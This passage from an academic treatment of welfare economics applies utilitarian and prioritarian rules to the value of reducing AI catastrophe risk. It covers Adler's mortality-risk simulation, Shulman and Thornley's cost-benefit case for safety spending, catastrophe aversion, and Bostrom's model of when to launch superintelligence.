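For a utilitarian the answer is 20 people, since each gains 0.05 expected units and together they gain one. A prioritarian needs more than 20 because a unit for someone at 40 has greater weight. With γ = 1, the ex ante prioritarian multiplies 20 by 77.5/40 and the ex post prioritarian multiplies it by 51/40. With γ = 2, the multipliers are (77.5/40)² and (49/40)². The second row of the table gives the same calculation for old people, who have already had most of their good years and so would be at 75 with a catastrophe and 80 without one.

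| People protected | Utilitarian | Ex post, γ = 1 | Ex ante, γ = 1 | Ex post, γ = 2 | Ex ante, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and well off (80 or 30) | 20 | 25 | 39 | 30 | 75 |
| Old and well off (80 or 75) | 200 | 387 | 399 | 750 | 795 |

(These figures apply the weight at level 40 to the whole unit. Allowing for the slight fall in weight between 40 and 41 would lower them by one or two per cent.)

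So if γ = 1, a safety measure for ten million young, well-off people would be worth as much as a one-unit gain for about 390,000 poor people on the ex post view and about 260,000 on the ex ante view. If γ = 2, the numbers are about 330,000 and 130,000. Both prioritarians favour the poor more than a utilitarian would, and the ex ante prioritarian does so by a much larger margin.

The two views can also depart from utilitarianism in opposite directions. If the person who could gain a unit were at 60 instead of 40, the ex post prioritarian with γ = 1 would need only 17 well-off people to match her gain, while the ex ante prioritarian would need 26. The departures are in opposite directions for any recipient between about 51 and 77.5. The ex post prioritarian thinks preventing an early death is more urgent than helping such a person, while the ex ante prioritarian thinks it is less urgent.

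The two views nearly agree about old people because old people would lose little in a catastrophe. Whether an old person reaches 75 or 80, her life as a whole has gone well, and the average weight between those levels is close to the weight at her expected level of 79.75. The views therefore differ in how much they favour the young. A utilitarian values a reduction in risk for the young person ten times as highly as the same reduction for the old one. On the ex post view the ratio is 15 if γ = 1 and 25 if γ = 2, but on the ex ante view it is between 10 and 11 in both cases.

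A catastrophe that killed almost everyone would also kill the poor. Suppose that a poor person will be at 40 without a catastrophe and 15 with one, half the well-off person's levels. She has 25 units to lose, half as many as the well-off person, so a utilitarian values her protection half as much. With γ = 1, both kinds of prioritarian value it exactly as much as the well-off person's, and with γ = 2 they value it twice as much. An AI safety measure therefore benefits the poor as well as the well off. The remaining conflict is about whether poor people would gain more from safety or from something else, and whether anyone should spend more on protection that mostly reaches the rich.

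### Moving the zero

The prioritarian answers also depend on where the scale of well-being has its zero, while the utilitarian answer stays at 20 people.

| Position of the zero | Well-off person's two levels | Poor person's level | Ex post, γ = 1 | Ex ante, γ = 1 | Ex post, γ = 2 | Ex ante, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units lower | 100 or 50 | 60 | 24 | 33 | 28 | 53 |
| As before | 80 or 30 | 40 | 25 | 39 | 30 | 75 |
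| 20 units higher | 60 or 10 | 20 | 28 | 58 | 30 | 165 |

The ex ante answers vary far more than the ex post ones. The ex ante prioritarian compares a poor person near the bottom of the well-being scale with a well-off person near the top, and the ratio of their weights is sensitive to where the scale's zero is set. The ex post prioritarian compares the poor person with someone who might die early and end up even lower than she is. Raising the zero increases the weights on both the poor person's benefit and the early death, so the changes largely cancel out.

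This gives the ex post formula a practical advantage here, but not in general, because the advantage depends on the poor person's level lying between the victim's two possible levels. An ex ante prioritarian who wants to say how many well-off people must be made safer to match a one-unit benefit to a poor person has to defend her choice of zero point carefully.

### Adler's simulation

Adler's 2025 book replaces these invented levels with US incomes and death rates. He calculates each person's social value of risk reduction (SVRR), the gain in social value per unit reduction in her current risk of death.

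The utilitarian SVRR is a person's expected lifetime well-being if she survives the present year, minus her lifetime well-being if she dies now. The ex post SVRR is the same difference after applying g to the well-being of each possible lifetime. The ex ante SVRR is the utilitarian SVRR multiplied by the slope of g at her expected lifetime well-being. With only two possible lifetimes, at 80 and 30, these become the two formulas above.

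Hammitt and Treich (2022), in *Prioritarianism and Fatality Risk Regulation*, found that the SVRR either rises with a person's baseline risk or doesn't depend on it. Adler's comparison of ex ante and ex post prioritarianism accounts for both possibilities, because a higher baseline risk raises the ex ante SVRR but doesn't change the ex post SVRR.

The simulation divides a population into 25 equal groups, one for each combination of five ages from 20 to 60 and five income levels. Average incomes run from about $22,000 in the lowest fifth to $135,000 in the highest, and richer people live somewhat longer. Well-being in a given year is the natural logarithm of that year's income minus the natural logarithm of $1,000, and lifetime well-being is the sum over all the years a person lives. A life spent on $1,000 a year, which is close to the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, therefore has a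 well-being of zero.

The table gives Adler's results for the lowest and highest income groups under utilitarianism, ex post prioritarianism and willingness to pay. Willingness to pay, the measure behind standard cost-benefit analysis, values a reduction in someone's risk at the amount of money she would give up for it. Each method's value for a 60-year-old in the lowest income group is set to 1, so the numbers can be compared across people within a method but not between methods.

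| Age | Utilitarian: low, top income | Ex post, γ = 1: low, top | Ex post, γ = 2: low, top | Willingness to pay: low, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8, 5.2 | 5.3, 5.3 | 12.2, 6.6 | 0.9, 10.5 |
| 30 | 2.5, 4.5 | 3.8, 3.8 | 6.5, 3.6 | 2.2, 24.0 |
| 40 | 2.0, 3.7 | 2.5, 2.7 | 3.5, 2.1 | 2.2, 25.3 |
| 50 | 1.5, 2.8 | 1.6, 1.8 | 1.9, 1.2 | 1.7, 19.8 |
| 60 | 1.0, 2.1 | 1.0, 1.2 | 1.0, 0.7 | 1.0, 12.6 |

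Utilitarians value protection for the rich about twice as highly as for the poor, because a rich person's extra years contain more well-being. Ex post prioritarians are almost neutral about income at γ = 1 and favour the poor at γ = 2. Adler shows that, on both ex ante and ex post prioritarianism, the SVRR at γ = 1 is equal for two people of the same age and with the same risks if one has a fixed multiple of the other's well-being in every year of life.

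Willingness to pay favours the rich by a factor of eleven or twelve. A rich person will pay more for the same safety largely because money matters less to her. Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026) reports Adler's objection that protection from lethal risks should not depend on what people can afford. His objection seems right for a prioritarian, and a utilitarian should agree with most of it.

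A prioritarian can still put more value on saving the better-off person. If two people have had equally good lives so far but one has a better future, the ex post prioritarian values her survival more, however concave g is, because both would have the same lifetime well-being if they died now and she would lose more by dying. The ex ante prioritarian may disagree, because a better future also raises her expected well-being and so lowers her weight.

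Suppose the well-off person's life would reach 120 instead of 80 without a catastrophe, and p is still 5%. With γ = 2, the ex post value of reducing her risk rises by 20% and the ex ante value falls by 19%. With γ = 1, both values rise. So an ex ante prioritarian with a steep g can care less about protecting people from a catastrophe because their lives would otherwise go better, which would be uncomfortable to tell them.

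### Who pays for the reduction

Adler also calculates the average cost per person at which a policy breaks even, shown in the table. Each policy lowers the risk of death this year by 1 in 100,000 on average and reduces people's incomes.

| Who gets the reduction, and who pays | Willingness to pay | Utilitarian | Ex post, γ = 1 | Ex post, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, equal payments | $96 | $50 | $65 | $94 |
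| Everyone, payments in proportion to income | $96 | $73 | $105 | $165 |
| The youngest, equal payments by all | $55 | $72 | $118 | $223 |
| The oldest, equal payments by all | $64 | $27 | $24 | $20 |
| The poorest, equal payments by all | $23 | $36 | $63 | $118 |
| The richest, equal payments by all | $270 | $68 | $66 | $67 |

When everyone benefits and pays equally, the ex post prioritarian will spend more on safety than the utilitarian. A person who dies this year will have had a short life, so safety helps her in her worst outcome. The payment lowers her well-being mainly in the outcomes where she survives, and a unit of well-being matters less there because she is better off.

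An ex ante prioritarian agrees with a utilitarian when the same person gains from a risk reduction and bears the loss. Suppose a person's well-being is 80 if she survives and 30 if she dies, and she can cut her risk of death from 5% to 4.9% by accepting a slightly lower level if she survives. On both views, she should give up at most 0.053 units. On the ex post prioritarian view, she should give up at most 0.083 units if γ = 1 and 0.140 if γ = 2.

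Adler's simulation leaves out the ex ante version, but we can estimate it roughly from the incomes and life expectancies he uses, by weighting each of the 25 groups by the slope of g at its expected lifetime well-being and repeating the calculation for a policy that protects everyone. Without the weights, the same method gives a figure within about a dollar of his utilitarian $50. With equal payments, the ex ante break-even cost is about $44 if γ = 1 and $39 if γ = 2. With payments in proportion to income, it is about $70 and $67, respectively.

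The ex ante prioritarian figures are lower than the utilitarian ones. Ex ante prioritarians give extra weight to the interests of poor people, who lose more well-being from each dollar they pay, but no extra weight to the outcome in which someone dies early. If the government charges everyone equally, a steeper g, which gives more priority to the worse off, makes ex ante prioritarians less willing to buy safety and ex post prioritarians more willing.

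### Replacing willingness to pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use willingness to pay to argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They consider only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. They want to show that the case doesn't depend on the value of future generations.

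The estimate of the danger comes mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and about 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. Together, these figures imply that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade.

Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If a catastrophe happened, at least five in nine people would die, so each American's risk of dying in one would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, the measures would save at least 181,500 lives in expectation.

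Shulman and Thornley then price each life at the value of a statistical life, which government agencies work out from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000, they would together spend $7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation uses $7 million as its lowest figure, and at that figure the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at once and the benefit comes after ten years. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion today, about 1.6 times the cost.

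The table below replaces the $7 million with Adler's break-even costs and keeps the rest of Shulman and Thornley's calculation. A cost of $50 for a reduction of 1 in 100,000 is equivalent to $5 million for each expected death prevented. The ex ante rows use the rough estimates above.

| Method | Value per expected death prevented, equal payments | Benefit ÷ cost | Value per expected death prevented, proportional payments | Benefit ÷ cost |
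|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay, from Adler's simulation | $9.6m | 2.2 | $9.6m | 2.2 |
| Utilitarian | $5.0m | 1.2 | $7.3m | 1.7 |
| Ex post, γ = 1 | $6.5m | 1.5 | $10.5m | 2.4 |
| Ex post, γ = 2 | $9.4m | 2.2 | $16.5m | 3.8 |
| Ex ante, γ = 1 | $4.4m | 1.0 | $7.0m | 1.6 |
| Ex ante, γ = 2 | $3.9m | 0.9 | $6.7m | 1.5 |

The programme is worthwhile on the ex post view however the government raises the money, but on the ex ante view it depends on who pays. With equal payments, the programme only just breaks even on the ex ante view if γ = 1 and falls short if γ = 2, but it passes if people pay in proportion to their incomes. Standard cost-benefit analysis, which uses willingness to pay, does not reflect this difference because it treats a dollar as the same loss whoever pays it.

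The substitution is rough. Adler simulates people aged 20 to 60 who face a risk this year, while Shulman and Thornley include children and old people and place the benefit ten years away. The two calculations also use dollars from different years. These differences could easily move a benefit-cost ratio of 0.9 or 1.2 to the other side of 1.

Much more depends on how far the measures would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend a figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that fit our evidence, and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of them. This is a guess, which they intend to be cautious. Their best estimate is 0.5 points, which multiplies every ratio in the table by five, and the programme then passes comfortably on every method. If the true effect were 0.02 points, the programme would fail on all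 of them.

AI safety accounts for little of the cost. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety research and governance. At their cautious value of $7 million per life and a discount rate of 7%, this spending is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The required reduction is about 1 in 36,000 on the least favourable ex ante figure in the table and about 1 in 150,000 on the most favourable ex post figure. A reader who thinks $10 billion of safety work would lower the risk by at least 1 in 10,000 should favour it on any of these views.

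The calculation so far counts only Americans. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points would prevent at least five million expected deaths worldwide, fewer than 4% of them American. Shulman and Thornley mention the benefit to other countries as an additional reason to act, but prioritarians have no reason to treat it as secondary, since a person's priority depends on her well-being, not her country. However, a prioritarian calculation that included everyone would need a different zero point for well-being from Adler's. On his scale, an extra year of living on $1,000 adds nothing to a life, so protecting people in extreme poverty would have almost no value.

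Counting everyone also means comparing the programme with other ways of helping the world's poor. Suppose, to simplify, that all five million people would be at 80 if they lived and 30 if they died, and use the weights for p = 5%. The $400 billion then buys each unit of well-being for $1,600. A utilitarian would instead spend the money on people at level 40 if it could raise them by one unit for less than that. The ex post prioritarian would do so at any price below about $2,000 if γ = 1, or $2,400 if γ = 2. For the ex ante prioritarian, the thresholds are $3,100 if γ = 1 and $6,000 if γ = 2. These thresholds are too high, because many of the people the programme protects are themselves poor.

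## Does it matter that an AI catastrophe would strike everyone at once?

Shulman and Thornley's calculation depends on how many deaths a programme would prevent in expectation, not on whether those people would have died together. An AI catastrophe would kill people together, while other AI failures, such as errors in medical software or crashes of self-driving cars, might kill them one at a time in many places. Some people think a single catastrophe is worse than scattered accidents that kill as many people in expectation, but some prioritarians think it is less bad.

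Suppose eight billion people will each have a lifetime wellbeing of 80 unless an AI failure cuts their lives short and leaves them at 30. The danger could be a shared risk, with a 1% chance that everyone dies early and a 99% chance that no one does. Or it could be scattered losses, where 1% of people are certain to die early but nobody can tell which ones. Either way, each person has a 1% risk and the expected number of early deaths is 80 million.

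Utilitarians are indifferent because expected well-being is 79.5 per person in both cases. Ex ante prioritarians are indifferent because each person has the same prospect in both. Ex post prioritarians give extra weight to lives at a well-being level of 30, but they are also indifferent because the expected number of those lives is the same. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call all three rules catastrophe neutral. Given two distributions of death tolls with the same average, a catastrophe-averse planner prefers the less spread-out one and a catastrophe-accepting planner the more spread-out one.

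Some reasons for caring whether people die together concern effects on others. Rheinberger and Treich recall an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of four aircraft is defective, but no one knows which. Each member faces the same risk however the family splits up. Schelling thought they should fly together, because a crash would then leave hardly anyone to mourn. The US President and Vice President, by contrast, travel separately so that one crash can't kill both.

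Effects like these belong in the well-being numbers. If every scattered death also lowered the well-being of four relatives by 2 units each, the loss per death would be 58 units instead of 50, and all three neutral rules would rank the scattered losses as worse. The harder question is whether dying together matters once the numbers include such effects.

### When everyone has the same interest

Expected EDE prioritarians think it matters that a catastrophe would strike everyone at once. They replace each outcome with its equally distributed equivalent, the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then take the average across outcomes. Bovens illustrates the first step with one person at 16 and another at 4. If g is the square root, these levels become 4 and 2, which average 3, so the outcome is as good as one with both people at 9. Their average level is 10, so the inequality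 makes the outcome one unit worse than if both were at 10.

A shared risk creates no inequality, because either everyone ends up at 80 or everyone ends up at 30. The expected EDE is 79.5. Scattered losses always leave 99% of people at 80 and 1% at 30, which is as good as everyone being at 79.2 if γ = 1, or 78.7 if γ = 2. For each rule, the table gives the level that would be equally good if everyone had it for certain.

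| Rule | Shared risk | Scattered losses |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| Ex ante, γ = 1 or 2 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| Ex post, γ = 1 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Ex post, γ = 2 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| Expected EDE, γ = 1 | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| Expected EDE, γ = 2 | 79.5 | 78.7 |

The expected EDE prioritarian agrees with the ex ante prioritarian about the shared risk and with the ex post prioritarian about the scattered losses. Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, presents this combination as the rule's main attraction. The rule works like an ex ante rule when risk creates no inequality, and like an ex post rule when the planner already knows the final distribution of well-being.

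The case for combining them is strong. Under the shared risk, nobody can gain at anyone else's expense, so if a certain 79.5 is exactly as good for each person as the risk, a planner who acts for their sake has no reason to prefer either. Under the scattered losses, she knows how many people will be at each level but not who they will be. If she would judge that distribution exactly as good as a certain 79.2 for everyone once she knew who they were, she should judge it the same way before she knows. Since 79.5 for everyone is better than 79.2 for everyone, the shared risk is less bad than the scattered losses. Ex post prioritarians have to reject the claim that the shared risk is as good as a certain 79.5 for everyone, and ex ante prioritarians have to reject the claim that the scattered losses are as good as a certain 79.2 for everyone.

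If policies must also rank by the average score of their outcomes, no other prioritarian rule will do. When everyone is equally well off, the score has to rise in a straight line with their level, or the planner would sometimes turn down a gamble that is better for all of them. An unequal outcome must then have the same score as its EDE. (The rule also matches Otsuka and Voorhoeve's verdicts in all four cases about Tom and Ted, provided we leave everyone else out.)

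For people in identical positions, the expected EDE prioritarian therefore values removing a shared risk exactly as a utilitarian does. She would allow the AI system from the earlier example, which raises everyone to 88 or, with a probability of one in ten, leaves everyone at 30. If the whole gain went to half the population, the expected EDE would be 81.9 with γ = 1 and 81.5 with γ = 2, compared with 80 for holding the system back. So someone can give priority to people who end up badly off and be no more cautious about extinction than a utilitarian.

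She is more worried about catastrophes that leave survivors. A 1.8% chance that five in nine people die early also means 80 million expected deaths, but with γ = 1 it lowers the expected EDE by 0.60 units, compared with 0.50 for a 1% chance that everyone dies. The extra loss comes from the inequality between the victims and the survivors. Anyone who finds it perverse that each expected death counts for less when nobody survives has a reason to doubt the rule.

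### Fair risks and large disasters

A planner who tries to share risks fairly may make large disasters more likely. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) proved a version of this for planners who judge outcomes only by the number of deaths.

Suppose one person is sure to die and another is safe. If each instead faced an independent 50% risk, the expected number of deaths would still be one, but there would be a one-in-four chance that both die and a one-in-four chance that neither does. A planner who prefers the equal risks must think that an even chance of no deaths or two deaths is better than one death for certain.

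The same holds for smaller risks. If two people have independent risks p and q, the probability that both die is pq. Moving the risks closer together, with their sum fixed, increases pq. If it increases by some amount, the probability that neither dies increases by the same amount, and the probability of exactly one death falls by twice as much. Write u(0), u(1) and u(2) for the planner's scores for no deaths, one and two. She always prefers the fairer risks only if

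u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1).

A catastrophe-averse planner needs the opposite inequality.

A planner of this kind treats known and unidentified victims alike because she counts only deaths. Since she wants risks to be fair, she must therefore also prefer exposing each of N people to an independent 1/N risk of death over the certain death of one of them whom nobody can yet identify. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) found that most respondents had the opposite preference.

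Keeney assumed that people's risks are independent. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018) point out that this makes his result less relevant to real catastrophes, and work out when it also holds for linked risks. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012) also extended the study of life-or-death prospects to linked risks and larger groups. Linked risks can remove the conflict. If a coin decides which of two people dies, their risks are equal and there is no chance that both die.

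The next table applies the three prioritarian rules to two people who will each be at 80 or 30. In every row, the expected number of early deaths is one, and g is the logarithm. As before, each score is the level that would be equally good if both people had it for certain.

| Who dies early | Ex ante | Ex post | Expected EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known person | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| One person, chosen by a coin | 55.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
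| Each with an independent 50% risk | 55.0 | 49.0 | 52.0 |
| Both or neither, with equal chances | 55.0 | 49.0 | 55.0 |

The ex ante prioritarian prefers equal risks and is indifferent to how they are correlated. She avoids Keeney's conflict because she evaluates each person's prospects instead of death tolls, but this also leads her to violate Dominance. The expected EDE prioritarian also prefers independent risks to a known victim, though not for the sake of fairness, since she thinks choosing the victim by coin toss is no better. She prefers independent risks because they give the two people a one-in-two chance of sharing a fate.

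For AI, the conflict could arise over where to try out new systems. Suppose a government could make a worldwide disaster less likely by having one region use a powerful system first, which would put the people there in more danger than everyone else. An ex ante prioritarian would count this against the plan if it gave them worse prospects than other people, even if the expected number of deaths stayed the same, while an ex post prioritarian would not.

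### Extra weight for catastrophes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, compares three dangers that a government could remove at the same cost. The first is a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, the second is a 50% chance of 400 deaths, and the third is a certainty of 200 deaths. Each has an expected toll of 200 deaths. Sunstein would remove the danger to 200 million people first, because he thinks losing them would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

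A prioritarian can build this judgement into her formula. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, test several ways of valuing safety for catastrophe aversion, and one prioritarian rule that has it applies a second concave function, H, to the total for each outcome:

Σₓ π(x) H( Σᵢ g(wᵢ(x)) )

If H is linear, this is ex post prioritarianism. If H is concave, each further death in the same outcome adds more to the loss than the one before. Expected EDE prioritarianism uses a convex H, so each further death adds less.

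For example, let g be the logarithm and let H(s) = −e^(−s), where s is the average logarithm. The shared risk is then as bad as putting everyone at 78.7, and the scattered losses are as bad as putting everyone at 79.2. For the two people in the last table, the scores from top to bottom are 49.0, 49.0, 46.2 and 43.6.

Bovens describes a concern that could motivate such a rule. A society as a whole may end up badly off if its average well-being is low compared with what it would have been in other states. A planner with only this concern applies g to average well-being in each state. If g is the logarithm, she scores the shared risk at 79.2 and the scattered losses at 79.5, the reverse of the expected EDE prioritarian's scores.

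But it is hard to say for whose sake she does this. In the worked example of catastrophe-averse prioritarianism, the planner would lower everyone from 80 to 78.7 to remove a 1% risk that lowers each person's expected wellbeing by half a unit. They all share the risk and would be better off in expectation if she left it alone. Sunstein's judgement may also depend heavily on the harm that 200 million deaths would do to the survivors and their country, which a planner can count directly without adding H.

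Surveys also give little support to catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. Of these, 13 showed catastrophe acceptance, three showed catastrophe aversion, and three were mixed. In a study they discuss by Keller and Sarin, people nearly always chose the option they considered fairer, which suggests that they dislike dooming some to save others.

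These results are weak evidence about extinction, since most of the surveys involved fewer than 1,000 lives. The answers also depend on wording. In one problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78% preferred a gamble that might save everyone when researchers described the options in terms of deaths, but 72% preferred the certain option when they described the same choice in terms of lives saved. People may also accept large catastrophes simply because they can't feel the difference between a thousand deaths and a million.

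### People whom the catastrophe can't affect

An expected EDE prioritarian has to know how people's risks are linked. In one of Adler's examples, Raj and Sadie each have an even chance of surviving. With the square root as g, the expected EDE is 85 if they live or die together, 83 if their risks are independent, and 81 if exactly one of them survives. An analyst who knew only each person's risk could apply the ex ante and ex post formulas, but not the expected EDE formula. Real risks are often linked, as when two people live near the same factory. For AI, the analyst would have to estimate both how likely each failure is and how much it raises the chance of others.

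Adler's appeal to a fully informed adviser did not refute her, but his example of Ernie showed that she can't set aside people whom the choice doesn't affect, including everyone who has already died. Other prioritarians can ignore the dead because including them never changes the ranking, but she needs an ethical reason to leave them out, and Adler asks what it could be. If she leaves them out, people drop out of her calculation as they die, which can lead her to abandon a plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

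Her verdict about extinction nearly disappears if she counts the dead. Suppose there are nine dead people for every living one, and that all the dead had a well-being of 20 (these figures are invented). With γ = 1, scattered losses among the living are then only 1.05 times as bad as the shared risk, instead of 1.56 times. Extinction no longer puts everyone in the same position, because most of the people in the calculation are already dead and stay at 20 whether or not it happens. She would also have each living person give up more well-being to cut the shared risk from 5% to 4.9%. The amount rises from 0.053 units, the same as the utilitarian's, to 0.079, close to the ex post prioritarian's 0.083.

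She can reply that the dead have nothing at stake. If a policy is best for every living person and no one alive would gain from another's loss, it seems strange to reject it because of how well people lived centuries ago. Adler doubts that even this kind of unanimity should carry so much weight. An even chance of everyone at 90 or everyone at 10 counts as equal to a certain 50 for everyone, although nobody will fare equally well under both policies. But unlike the case of Lillian and Maya, this example reveals no hidden conflict between people, so the appeal to shared interests remains mostly convincing.

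The reply still has a drawback. If the planner counts only the people a choice affects, the EDE of an outcome changes from one choice to the next. She can no longer give each outcome a fixed score and take the average, which was supposed to be an advantage of her rule over the ex ante one. She can explain well why the shared interests of the living matter, but she has no simple formula that accounts for them in a world with a long past.

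### Extinction or accidents

We can compare the rules by finding how large a risk of extinction would be as bad, under each rule, as 80 million scattered deaths. The table uses the same eight billion people and leaves out grief, damage to institutions and people not yet born.

| Rule | Equally bad chance of extinction | Expected deaths from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, ex ante and ex post | 1% | 80 million |
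| Expected EDE, γ = 1, living people only | 1.56% | 125 million |
| Expected EDE, γ = 2, living people only | 2.62% | 210 million |
| Expected EDE, γ = 1, with the dead included | 1.05% | 84 million |
| Catastrophe-averse, as in the worked example | 0.59% | 47 million |

So a government that could either remove a 1% risk of extinction or prevent 60 million scattered accidental deaths should remove the risk under any of the three neutral rules. An expected EDE prioritarian who counts only the living would prevent the accidents instead. A catastrophe-averse planner would remove the risk even if the accidents were going to kill 100 million people.

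The ex ante entry assumes that accidents threaten everyone equally. If they threatened only a tenth of the population, each facing a 10% risk, an ex ante prioritarian with γ = 1 would count them as about 3% worse than if everyone shared the risk equally. The difference would grow if she could identify the victims more precisely, up to the factor of nearly 1.6 between known and statistical victims.

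None of these adjustments is as large as the disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean estimate was more than three times the median, while the largest factor in the table is 2.6. A planner choosing between preventing extinction and preventing scattered accidents will usually learn more from estimating the two death tolls more accurately than from deciding whether it matters that people die together.

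## Launching superintelligence sooner or later

A government that delays AI to make it safer also delays any cures AI would bring, and some people will die waiting for them. Many of them will be old, ill or poor, and prioritarians may want to give such people extra weight. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that priority to the worse off therefore favours an earlier launch. His argument suits ex ante prioritarians better than ex post ones, who can draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

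### Surgery rather than roulette

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Bostrom considers only how launching it would affect people who already exist. He compares a launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. Critics of AI companies often compare a launch to Russian roulette, but that comparison leaves out these deaths, since someone who declines to play roulette is safe.

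In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. This is roughly the gap between global life expectancy, 73, and the median age, a little over 30. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. When x is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy as long as

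(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live if the launch succeeded. If success meant 60 more years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom's later models let the risk of catastrophe fall while people wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, life expectancy is highest with a launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. Waiting is worth less if safety research hardly reduces the risk, and long waits are unnecessary if it reduces the risk very quickly. He also expects research to go fastest once researchers can test the actual system. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully.

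### How much risk each view accepts

Bostrom doesn't recalculate the 97% threshold for the different versions of prioritarianism, but we can do so with his figures. Suppose that everyone is 30 and that a person's well-being equals the number of years they live. Everyone's well-being is then 70 without superintelligence, 1,430 if a launch succeeds and 30 if it fails. The middle row of the table uses these levels, and the other rows change the life expectancy after a success.

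| Years left after a successful launch | Utilitarian, ex ante and expected EDE | Ex post, γ = 1 | Ex post, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 23% | 14% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 78% | 42% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.996% | 92% | 43% |

Since everyone is alike and shares the same fate, the ex ante and expected EDE prioritarians agree with the utilitarian. The ex post prioritarian accepts less risk because she gives more weight to the 40 years each person would lose in a failed launch than to 40 years added to an already very long life.

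With γ = 2, this prioritarian will never accept a risk above 43%, however long people would live after a success. Changing Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years to a million makes almost no difference to the risk she will accept, though some readers of his paper complained that 1,400 was arbitrary and a million as defensible.

The calculation treats each life expectancy as an exact lifespan. Bostrom's timing models instead use a constant yearly chance of dying. Making that change here raises the ex post thresholds to 79% and 50%, because some people would then die young even without superintelligence.

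The thresholds also differ between people. The next table uses 1,400 years again and shows the result of each rule for a population in which everyone is alike.

| Population | Utilitarian and ex ante | Ex post, γ = 1 | Ex post, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, with 40 years left | 97.1% | 78% | 42% |
| The same, but life is half as good until a successful launch | 98.6% | 81% | 42% |
| Aged 70, with 15 years left | 98.9% | 94% | 81% |

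Bostrom is right that people with worse lives can rationally accept more risk, but in this example the difference is small. Age matters much more to the ex post prioritarian, because someone who dies in a failed launch at 30 has had a much shorter life than someone who dies in it at 70.

### Who is worse off when some people cannot wait

Bostrom gives two reasons why priority to the worse off favours launching superintelligence sooner. People who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose from a launch and more to gain. The sick and the old also can't wait until a launch becomes safer. If their interests get extra weight, the best launch date is earlier.

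Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so they can't wait longer for superintelligence. Their populations are younger, which narrows the difference, but people in rich countries live so much longer that a gap remains.

He doesn't give a formal prioritarian model of this argument, even in his appendices. He measures how badly off people are by how they would fare without superintelligence. That puts him closer to the ex ante version, because the weights depend on people's prospects before anyone knows how the launch will go. The match isn't exact, since the ex ante formula uses a person's expected well-being under each policy, including the risk of the launch itself. An ex post prioritarian would also consider who would be badly off after a failed launch. A healthy 30-year-old in a rich country would fare well without superintelligence,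 but if a launch killed her, she would be one of the worst-off people in history.

The appendices use a function of the same form as Atkinson's, with a parameter also called γ and usually set at 0.26. Here γ represents people's reluctance to gamble with their own remaining years of life, which Bostrom keeps separate from priority to the worse off.

To compare the old with the young, a prioritarian must also decide how the length of a life affects how well off someone is. Bostrom considers four answers.

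| What makes a person better off | Who gains priority | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years remaining | The old | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| More years in total | People whose whole lives will be shorter | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| More years up to about 70, with little added after that | The young | Much later |

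He rejects the second answer with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and the only dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong for the 10-year-old to have a stronger claim just for having lived fewer years so far. Counting the total years in each life gives them equal claims, which seems right.

On the third answer, the worst-off people in rich countries are those aged about 80. Younger people can expect decades of medical progress, and the very oldest have already outlived almost everyone. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the pattern harder to work out.

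An ex post prioritarian can accept Bostrom's verdict about the two patients and still give extra weight to the young in an AI catastrophe. The disease would kill both patients at 30, but a failed launch would kill one at 10 and the other at 20. She counts total years of life, as Bostrom prefers, and if everyone dies on the same day, the youngest have the smallest totals. So the third answer favours an earlier launch if the weights depend on people's default prospects, and it can favour a later one if they depend on outcomes.

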